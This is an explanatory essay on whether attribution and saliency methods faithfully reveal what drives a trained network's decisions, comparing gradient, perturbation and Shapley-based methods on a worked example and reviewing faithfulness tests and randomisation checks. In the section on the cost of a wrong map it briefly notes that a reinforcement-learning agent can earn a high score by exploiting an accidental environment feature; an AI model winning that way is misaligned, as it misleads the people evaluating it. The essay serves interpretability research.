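# Do attribution scores show what drives a trained network's decisions?

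## What is an attribution score, and what would make it faithful?

An attribution score is a number that a method assigns to one part of a neural network's input, meant to measure how much that part mattered to a particular output. A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of multiplications and simple non-linear steps. The multipliers, called weights, start out random, and training adjusts them bit by bit until the outputs are good. A trained network can work very well, but it may have millions of weights that no programmer chose, and inspecting them one at a time explains almost nothing. Attribution methods instead explain an output in terms of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the task as dividing the credit or blame for a single prediction among the input's features.

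### One frame of Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball bouncing, and the ball knocks bricks out of a wall at the top. Researchers can train a program, called an agent, to play the game by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the game returns points, and training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more points more likely. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) studied such agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They shrank each frame to a grey square of 80 by 80 pixels, so the network receives 6,400 brightness values. It outputs one number, called a logit, for each action the game allows, such as moving the paddle left or right. A final step turns the logits into probabilities, and the action with the largest logit is the most probable.

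The policy is the whole function from what the agent observes to its choice of action. A policy can map each situation to a single action or give a probability for every action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The Breakout agent's policy gives probabilities. The agent also keeps a memory of earlier frames, which helps because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving.

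A saliency map gives every pixel or small patch in a frame an attribution score and shows the scores as colours over the frame. In Breakout, the map might be bright around the ball and the paddle and dark over the rest of the screen. The colours follow no common convention, so a reader who confuses two schemes will misread the map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes maps in which red marks inputs that raise the chosen output and blue marks inputs that lower it. Greydanus and colleagues instead use blue for the choice of action and red for a second output of the same network, its estimate of the points still to come.

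### Three senses of "mattered"

Suppose the network moves the paddle left and the attribution map highlights the ball. Saying that the ball "mattered" could mean at least three things.

One is local sensitivity, or how much the output responds to a tiny change in the input. If brightening a single pixel very slightly makes the logit for "left" climb steeply, the pixel has a large slope, or gradient, and gradient-based methods give it a high score. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes gradients this way, as the response of a prediction to infinitesimally small changes. A steep slope shows what could change the output from its current value, which may have little to do with what produced that output. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) gives the example of a photograph that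 a network labels "scooter". The empty street has high sensitivity because adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score, but the street is hardly what makes this a picture of a scooter. A feature that did produce the output can also have zero slope. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that an output can level off once a feature has raised it as high as it will go, so a little more of that feature changes nothing.

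Contribution, unlike sensitivity, has to be measured against something. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For a network, a reference input called the baseline represents that absence. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition; Sarpong and Commey also list the average over the data, a randomly drawn training example and a blurred copy of the input. Breakout's background is black, so an empty stretch of screen is identical in the frame and in a black baseline. Comparing the two can give that stretch no credit, even if the network relied on the absence of a ball there. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that the units differ too: sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, and contribution is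 in units of output. Ranking pixels by one and reading the ranking as the other therefore confuses two different quantities. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can satisfy both even a weak version of the local notion and the requirement that scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

The remaining sense concerns the world outside the network. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) describe the causal order of a game in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. The game keeps a hidden state that records where everything is and draws the pixels from it, and the network computes logits from the pixels. Saliency methods change the pixels directly by blurring the ball or painting it grey, which produces a picture the game would never draw. Moving the ball in the game's state produces another ordinary frame. The question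 of what the agent would have done had the ball been elsewhere is about a change to the state, and so is the claim that a highlighted brick wall shows the agent is aiming for a tunnel. Editing pixels is still an informative experiment on the network, but it does not settle whether the network responds to the ball as a ball.

An example from Ancona and colleagues shows how slope and contribution can rank inputs differently. A saver has $100,000 in one investment and $1,000 in another. Over ten years, each dollar in the first becomes $1.05 and each dollar in the second becomes $10, so a simple model forecasts a total of $115,000. By slope, the second investment matters about ten times as much, so an extra dollar should go there. By contribution, measured against a baseline of nothing invested, the first matters far more because it accounts for $105,000 of the forecast and the second for $10,000.

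The original example can be extended to include a decision by a lender's program, which approves a loan if the forecast passes $100,000. Blanking out the first figure on the form makes the program refuse the loan. But money that a saver keeps out of one fund usually ends up somewhere else. If the saver had put all $101,000 into the second fund, the forecast would have been $1,010,000, and if all of it had gone into the first, $106,050. The program would therefore still have approved the loan if the saver had dropped either fund and put its money into the other.

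None of these answers is wrong, but people misinterpret a map when they compute it in one sense and read it in another. Sarpong and Commey call one such confusion, between attribution and causal effect, a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) explicitly warns readers not to assume that the image components it finds to be locally sensitive are causally relevant.

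### Faithful, or only convincing

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the network's output depends on, and plausible if it convinces the person looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping these properties separate, and recent surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) repeat the distinction. Either property can occur without the other. For example, Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems that add a text generator to a model and train it on explanations written by people. The output will sound like something a person would say, but nothing in that training ties it to what the model did. Their most serious example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A persuasive but false explanation would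 leave the judge worse off than one that nobody would believe.

Looking at a saliency map does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not understand it can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how the task should be done. Ancona and colleagues similarly object that people favour attribution maps that match their expectations, which puts methods that may reflect the network more closely at a disadvantage.

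In the Breakout frame, a human player watches the ball and the paddle, so a map that highlights both looks right. If the network actually relied on an accidental mark in a corner of the screen, an accurate map would highlight that corner and look wrong, while a map that only traced the outlines of the objects would look fine. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when a map looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. Judging maps by eye favours the expected picture, so it is most misleading when the network is doing something unexpected, which is when an accurate map would be most useful.

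Measuring whether explanations help people does not show whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer. The format of an explanation may also add bias. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) hypothesizes that heat maps give people a stronger sense of having learned something than bar charts do, even when both show the same information.

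The practice persists. In a user study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a new attribution method for images, participants saw four heat maps side by side and answered the question "Which heatmap provides the clearest and most accurate explanation?" They could judge clarity, but they had no way to see how accurately each map represented the network.

Plausibility has some value, since people can learn from a map only if they can read it. Greydanus and colleagues set out to make maps that people without training in machine learning could interpret. They also argue for blurring patches of the frame instead of relying on slopes. A slope can point towards changes that have no physical meaning and lead away from any realistic image, whereas blurring the ball in effect gives the policy less precise information about where the ball is. This is a reason to expect a more meaningful map, but whether the map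 is also faithful remains to be tested.

### What a wrong map costs

These maps are a standard tool for explaining trained policies. Saulières counts 54 works that explain an agent's individual actions by the importance of input features, and 32 of them use saliency maps, mostly on Atari games. One purpose of the maps, according to Greydanus and colleagues, is to find out whether agents make their decisions for the right or the wrong reasons. Behaviour alone may not show this, because an agent that earns a high score by exploiting an accidental feature of its environment can play just like one with a sound strategy for as long as that feature remains.

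So when a map highlights the right places, the engineer concludes that the network is sound. If the map is unfaithful, the engineer stops looking for a fault that is still there, and the fault becomes apparent only when the environment changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes similar harms with classifiers. A clinician who uses an explanation to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence ends up trusting the diagnosis on the wrong grounds. A developer looking for the source of an error corrects the wrong thing.

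Faithfulness matters even more for policies because people draw broader conclusions from a policy's maps than from a classifier's. An agent acts thousands of times, and each action affects what it observes next. Atrey and colleagues note that researchers therefore use maps to judge an agent's internal representations and its behaviour over many frames, whereas they usually use a classifier's maps to rate pixels in one image. Inferring that an agent is tracking a target because certain pixels changed its logits is a large step, and it relies heavily on the observer's expectations.

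### Evidence when nobody knows the true workings

Researchers have no list of what a network really relies on to check attribution scores against. Wang and colleagues note that a prediction is one number and the input has thousands of features, so infinitely many sets of scores would add up to the same prediction. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to work indirectly, by deriving from the scores an effect that should be observable.

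Jacovi and Goldberg identified, without endorsing, three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning, so explanations should not change much when the input barely changes. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so erasing the parts with the highest scores should change the decision. All three are open to doubt. For example, two programs can sort the same list correctly by quite different procedures, and in most networks the inputs interact.

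Shanklin and colleagues start by arguing that attribution scores can be checked for accuracy only against a definite claim, and that the scores alone don't determine what that claim is. A user might read the scores as predictions of how much the output will move under given changes, which can be tested by comparing predicted and actual movement. A user might instead think the output depends on the top-scoring inputs, which can be tested by removing them, or that those inputs are sufficient by themselves, which can be tested by removing everything else. These tests can disagree about the same map. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and the map marks only one. If everything except the marked dog is removed, the label "dog" survives, so the map passes the test of sufficiency. If only the marked dog is removed, the label still survives because of the other dog, so the map fails the test of dependence.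 Which result matters depends on how the user interpreted the map.

In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They proposed that an explanation should attribute causes to the model accurately and also match the behaviour that people will infer from it. By that standard, a map of Breakout could report pixel effects correctly and still fall short if everyone who saw it formed a false belief about the agent's strategy.

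A check that alters the input must also produce inputs that the network's training prepared it to handle. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that when researchers alter pixels and the network's output score drops, the reason may be that the network never saw anything like the altered image in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of faithfulness, which also requires the attribution scores to predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance. It is not clear that a game frame with a grey square over it meets the condition on inputs. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting a clue in the training data, so that they know at least one thing the network ought to rely on, and then checking whether the attribution map marks it.

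It is easier to show that a method is unfaithful than that it is faithful, because one counterexample is enough. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the field was habitually producing such counterexamples, and called this unproductive, since any explanation short enough to read simplifies the network and will be wrong somewhere. They wanted researchers to assess how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and region of inputs instead. A method might do well enough on the sentiment of film reviews and badly on question answering. Similarly, a good result on one agent playing Breakout doesn't establish how far the method can be trusted on another agent, or on the same agent in a part of the game that the test never reached.

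## What does each attribution method measure?

The meaning of an attribution score depends on the calculation behind it, and the calculations differ a good deal. A function with three inputs is enough to show how, and a reader can check every number by hand:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 10·x₃

Suppose f is an agent's logit for moving left. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are two cues that the ball is on the left. Either cue at full strength brings the first term to its maximum of 1. The input x₃ is a bonus object that would add 10 to the logit if it appeared. In the current frame, both cues are at full strength and the bonus object is absent, so the input is (1, 1, 0) and f equals 1. At the baseline (0, 0, 0), f equals 0.

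### Slopes at the present input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, scored each pixel by its slope, or gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ. They reasoned that a network is roughly linear near a given image, with these slopes as its weights, so a large slope marks an influential pixel. Backpropagation, the backward pass through the layers also used in training, computes all the slopes at once. For colour images, they ignored the slopes' signs and kept the largest of each pixel's three colour slopes, so their maps can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

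The gradient measures local sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is 2, well past the point where the first term stops rising, so a small change to either cue leaves the output unchanged. A small change to x₃ changes the output by ten times as much. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 10).

The two cues produced the entire output but get scores of zero, a problem known as saturation. The bonus object gets the highest score even though it is absent, because its slope measures how the output would change if the object started to appear, as with the empty street in the scooter photograph.

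Attribution scores also depend on the choice of output. A class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall, so in a related technique Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores instead. But a pixel can make "left" more probable by lowering the logit for "right", and a map of the "left" logit will not show that effect.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a pixel's slope can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times and average the gradients:

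SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at n noisy copies of x

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range worked well, and that the maps barely changed beyond 50 noisy copies. If the example's inputs range from 0 to 1, noise of 20% brings x₁ + x₂ below 1 in only about one copy in 5,000, so SmoothGrad gives (0.0002, 0.0002, 10). SmoothGrad measures average sensitivity in a small neighbourhood, and it cannot fix saturation when the flat region is wider than the noise. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye and acknowledged that the speckle in a raw gradient map might be a faithful description of the network.

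Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at any ReLU that output 0. Guided Backpropagation also blocks any negative signal from the layer above, which removes the influence of units that push the output down. The maps are crisp, but the paper acknowledges that they are not true gradients.

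The example shows the consequence. A network could compute f in either of these ways, which agree at every possible input:

- 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 10·x₃
- x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 10·x₃

In the first network the ReLU is off, so nothing reaches the cues and the scores are (0, 0, 10). In the second, the ReLU is on and its contribution is negative. An ordinary gradient would subtract that contribution and leave 0, but Guided Backpropagation discards it, so the scores are (1, 1, 10). A Guided Backpropagation score measures how strongly an input feeds the parts of the network that raise the output, and it depends on the network's structure as well as the function it computes.

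Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of an image. Each filter produces a grid of activity, called a channel, that records where the filter found its pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last such layer, where they expect the channels to respond to things like object parts. They first compute the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every channel, then average the slopes within each channel k to get a weight wₖ. The map adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

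map(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j) )

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activity of channel k in cell (i, j). If a cell has one channel with activity 3 and weight 0.5 and another with activity 2 and weight −1, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the cell stays blank, even though the first channel provides some evidence for the class. Grad-CAM measures where the layer is active in channels that, on average, raise the output. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was only 14 by 14, so the method could locate an animal but not its stripes. The three-input function has no channels, so Grad-CAM does not apply to it.

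### Shares of a difference from the baseline

For a linear function, multiplying each weight by its input gives exactly what that input added to the total. Gradient times input applies this to networks, scoring each input as xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The score estimates how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant along the way. In the example, the scores are 1 × 0, 1 × 0 and 0 × 10, which are all 0. The absent object no longer gets a misleading score of 10, but the cues still score 0.

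Smilkov and colleagues point out that, because of the multiplication, the map of a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball if 0 encodes black. They also warn that some of the sharpness in such maps may come from the picture itself rather than from the network.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, handles saturation by also looking at slopes along the way from the baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the slope over the journey, and multiplies by the distance that input travelled:

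IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

On the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), the inputs at stage α are (α, α, 0), so x₁ + x₂ is 2α. The slope for each cue is 1 until α reaches one half and 0 afterwards, which averages to 0.5. Each cue changes by 1 along the line, so it scores 0.5. The slope for x₃ is 10 throughout, but x₃ doesn't change, so it scores 0. The scores (0.5, 0.5, 0) add up to the whole difference in output. Each score measures an input's share of the change in output as all the inputs move together from the baseline to their present values.

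A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. With 25 equal steps, each cue in the example gets 0.48, so the total is 4% short. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral for most networks, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise checking the total each time.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output value and hands it back layer by layer. In the simplest rule from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each fed in:

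relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where Rₖ is the relevance of unit k, aᵢ is the activity of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight between them. LRP measures an input's share of the output under the chosen rule for dividing it, so changing the rule changes the answer. Take the second wiring of f. The output of 1 consists of 1 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from the ReLU, which must pass its −1 back in turn. If only the cues receive it, they get −0.5 each, and the final scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the constant inside the ReLU takes a share as well, each cue gets −1 and the scores are (0, 0, 0).

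A common version of LRP assigns the constant its share of the credit. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP can reduce to gradient times input, and Ancona and colleagues proved that this common version is equivalent to gradient times input in any network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each unit's activity with its activity at the baseline, so it can pass credit back even where the gradient is zero. In this example, it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's scores were usually close to those of Integrated Gradients, but that the method failed on recurrent networks whose gates multiply signals together, a common design for an agent's memory.

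### Removing inputs and measuring the output

Occlusion needs no slopes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), a grey square moves across a photograph while the experimenters record the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian but not the ball in the picture, the network's top label changed to "tennis ball". For a single input the score is

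f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to its baseline value)

which measures how much the output falls when that input alone goes missing. Some researchers have designed versions for agents, including the blurring that Greydanus and colleagues use.

In the example, removing x₁ leaves f(0, 1, 0) = 1, removing x₂ leaves f(1, 0, 0) = 1, and x₃ is already zero, so the scores are (0, 0, 0). The first two cues are redundant, since either one alone keeps the output at 1. Removing both takes the output from 1 to 0, so the pair has a score of 1. The size of the occluding square therefore affects the scores. When Ancona and colleagues occluded a photograph with squares of various sizes, only the larger ones produced a map that concentrated on the main subject. Occlusion can also be slow, since it runs the network again for every position.

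RISE removes inputs in random combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by many random masks, run the network on each result, and score a pixel by the average output over the masks that kept it:

RISEᵢ(x) = average of f(x · M) over masks M with Mᵢ = 1

RISE draws its masks on a coarse grid and then enlarges them, because switching single pixels off at random can disrupt a network's output for reasons unrelated to the picture. Suppose each input in the example is kept with probability one half. The output is 1 whenever x₁ is kept, so x₁ scores 1, and so does x₂. Keeping x₃ makes no difference, so its score is the average over the four combinations of the other two, three of which give 1. The scores are (1, 1, 0.75). An input that the function ignored would also get 0.75. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a RISE score, apart from the effect of the blurred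 mask edges, as the mean prediction when a pixel is included. Zero does not mean "no effect", so a user must compare scores within a map.

LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. For an image, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and records the outputs. It then looks for a linear function g of which patches are present that minimises

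Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

The weight π(z) is larger for altered images closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the scores. LIME measures how much a patch's presence changes the output on average, under the chosen alterations and weights. If the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ have equal weight, the best fit gives each cue 0.5. If removing a cue divides a combination's weight by ten, each cue gets only 0.09, because the fit mostly reflects what happens when one cue is removed and the other remains. In both cases x₃ gets 0.

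LIME also relies on describing an image by which patches are present or absent. The LIME paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which this description cannot explain. But the method has exposed real faults. When a classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class.

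Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. The inputs are the players. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The weights are equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much input i changes the output when it is added. Adding x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before x₂, and changes nothing in the other half. Its average is 0.5, the same as for x₂. Adding x₃ never changes the output because its value equals the baseline. The Shapley values are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), and each measures the average effect of adding an input to those already present.

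An image of 100 by 100 pixels has far too many pixel orderings to compute Shapley values exactly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of approximations that includes a version of LIME with weights chosen so that the fit recovers Shapley values. It defines v(S), the value of a set of inputs S, as the expected output given the inputs in S. Most networks cannot run with inputs missing, so the calculation has to fill them in. The result depends on whether it accounts for how inputs vary together.

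Here are the scores for the same function at the same input, with a baseline of zero wherever the method needs one:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| SmoothGrad (20% noise) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| Guided Backpropagation (first or second wiring) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP (constant takes a share, or doesn't) | 0 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 | 0 |
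| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| LIME (steep or equal weights) | 0.09 or 0.5 | 0.09 or 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

### What the axioms promise

Nobody disputes the arithmetic in that table, so choosing between the rows requires another argument. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experimental argument but gave up because no test they could think of isolated a method's own faults. Instead, they listed properties, or axioms, that any good method should have, and designed Integrated Gradients to satisfy them.

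Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both have this property. It rules out the zeros from gradient times input, since the scores must add up to the difference of 1. It is useful when the output is an amount, such as an insurance premium, and the user wants it itemised. But completeness fixes only the total, so (0.5, 0.5, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (−99, 100, 0) all satisfy it.

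Bach and colleagues made the same point about their own method, warning that scores can add up to the output without being unique or meaningful. One of their counterexamples divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. Applied to 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 1, that rule gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 1, but x₂ gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

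Linearity requires that if a function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. For the sum of min(1, x₁ + x₂) and 10·x₃, for example, a linear method can score the two parts separately and add the results. This makes the scores of combined models predictable. Linearity doesn't determine how to divide the credit within min(1, x₁ + x₂), where the inputs interact, and most of the difficulty in a deep network is of that kind. There is also a proven limit on what methods that satisfy both linearity and completeness can reveal about a network's behaviour.

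The null player axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any input the function never uses. RISE violates it, since it gave an unused input a score of 0.75. Integrated Gradients satisfies it, and so do Shapley values if missing inputs are filled in from a fixed baseline. But Integrated Gradients also gives a zero to x₃, the input on which f depends most steeply, so a zero on a map does not show that the network ignores that part of the input.

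Sundararajan and colleagues added implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with identical outputs for every input must get identical scores. Guided Backpropagation breaks this rule, as shown above. The axiom suits someone who wants to know how outputs depend on inputs, but someone studying a network's internal computation might reasonably want scores that change when that computation changes.

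Some arguments for an attribution method rest on a proof that only that method satisfies a given list of axioms. Lundberg and Lee proved such a result for Shapley values. Their conditions are completeness, a score of zero for missing features, and consistency, which means an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method in its class that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four repaired sets of axioms, one of which combines linearity, completeness and the null player axiom with a condition called symmetric monotonicity.

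Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Along that line x₁ is always the smaller value, so it alone determines the output, and the scores are (1, 0). For Shapley values, each input is either fully present or fully absent. The output stays at 0 until both are present, so whichever input is added second raises it by 1, and averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the methods "somewhat subjective". Wang and colleagues regard the axioms behind these methods as desirable but warn that they may not be enough to produce a meaningful explanation.

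A method with good axioms can still help find faults in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules and saw that several atoms had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. This led them to inspect the architecture, and they found that it did not properly combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

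### How the baseline changes the answer

The axioms take the baseline as given, and somebody has to choose it. Integrated Gradients gives these scores for the same function and the same input (1, 1, 0), with four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Scores for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 10 | 0.5, 0.5, −10 | −9 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 6 | 0, 0, −5 | −5 |
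| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Shapley values computed with the same single baselines are identical. The baseline in the second row is a frame in which the bonus object was present. Compared with that frame, the object's absence is by far the most important fact about the current one, because x₃ goes from 1 to 0 along a slope of 10. The baseline in the third row could be an average over many frames. Its two cues at half strength already bring the first term to its maximum, so raising them to full strength adds nothing. The baseline in the last row already contains one cue, so the second adds nothing.

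Every row is complete and correct, but each uses a different baseline and so measures something different. If an attribution map doesn't state its baseline, the reader has to guess what it measures.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the scores roughly divide up the output itself. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance can have a score of zero for "elephant", but with that photograph as the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both contain no signal, and Sundararajan and colleagues favour black partly because it may give cleaner pictures of edges, a reason based on plausibility rather than faithfulness. For text they use a vector of zeros, which does not correspond to any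 word the network could receive.

Choosing a neutral baseline is even harder for a policy, because the agent may strongly prefer one action when the screen is blank.

### How far the methods disagree on real networks

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to four tasks. They scored how similarly two methods ranked the features of the same prediction, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. The median score was below 0.5.

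More recent work suggests that how much the methods disagree depends on how their formulas differ. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) compares three methods on networks that predict behaviour from brain scans. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input was at least 0.96 for every model. The plain gradient's correlation with either was near zero or slightly negative, reaching −0.35 with Integrated Gradients in one model. The definitions explain this pattern, since Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and gradient times input both multiply a slope by the input's value, while the plain gradient leaves the value out. The first two methods give identical scores if the network is linear. The paper sensibly treats their high correlation as consistency between two related calculations, not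 as evidence that either is faithful.

Attribution methods can even agree because they share a weakness. *Feature salience* (2026) tests whether they respond to features that help with the task or merely to features that stand out. With a few exceptions, lightening part of the images raised that part's relative importance scores, and darkening it lowered them. Watermarks scored highly under the usual colour encoding, but most methods gave them less importance when the experimenters inverted the encoding so that the watermarks had low pixel values. Whether the watermark was tied to the correct answer during training had a detectable effect, but it explained at most 3% of the variation in the watermark's scores. Agreement among several of these methods would therefore mostly reflect pixel values.

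*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) uses tasks built from the logical operations AND, OR and XOR, where the experimenters know which inputs are irrelevant. The scores of irrelevant inputs were often strongly correlated with the inputs to the logical operations. The correlation was strongest for methods based on backpropagation, weaker for relatives of Grad-CAM, and weakest for methods that alter the input and use only the output. The paper cautions that the correlation is hard to interpret because it might reflect something real inside the model.

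Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting maps is correct, because the methods measure different quantities. This is true of a gradient and an occlusion score, which can differ even on the simple function above without either being wrong. But if two programs are meant to approximate the same Shapley values, fill in missing inputs the same way, and still return different rankings, at least one approximation is poor. Using more samples, or calculating the values exactly on a smaller model, can show which.

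## Do the scores change when the network's weights are randomised?

Training changes only a network's weights, so replacing them with random numbers erases what it learned but keeps its layers and connections. Suppose an engineer does this to the Breakout agent. If the saliency map of a frame still highlights the ball and the paddle, those highlights do not depend on training, so the same highlights on the trained agent's map are not evidence that it learned to follow the ball.

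Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this reasoning into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which began the practice of checking attribution methods by randomisation. The parameter randomisation test replaces learned weights with random ones. The label randomisation test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. Neither test requires knowing what the network relies on. Both check for invariance, meaning that the scores stay the same when the network or its data changes. Debugging, for example, depends on the weights, so a method whose scores don't depend on them cannot help with it.

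The tests are now routine. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask for the result of at least one of them, and advise against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning only on a method that is largely insensitive to the weights. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the parameter test to explanations of a weather-forecasting network, for Hurricane Laura and for two pools of 50 other forecasts. Researchers have also tried it on Atari agents, and they use random-weight controls for language models.

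### Randomising one layer after another

Adebayo and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, a large convolutional network that classifies photographs from ImageNet. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. On MNIST, the small convolutional network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly and the fully connected network 98.7%.

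In the main version of the parameter test, the experimenters randomise the layers one by one, starting nearest the output, and compute new maps after each step until no learned weights are left. Inception v3 took 17 steps. A second version randomises a single layer and keeps the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer. The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

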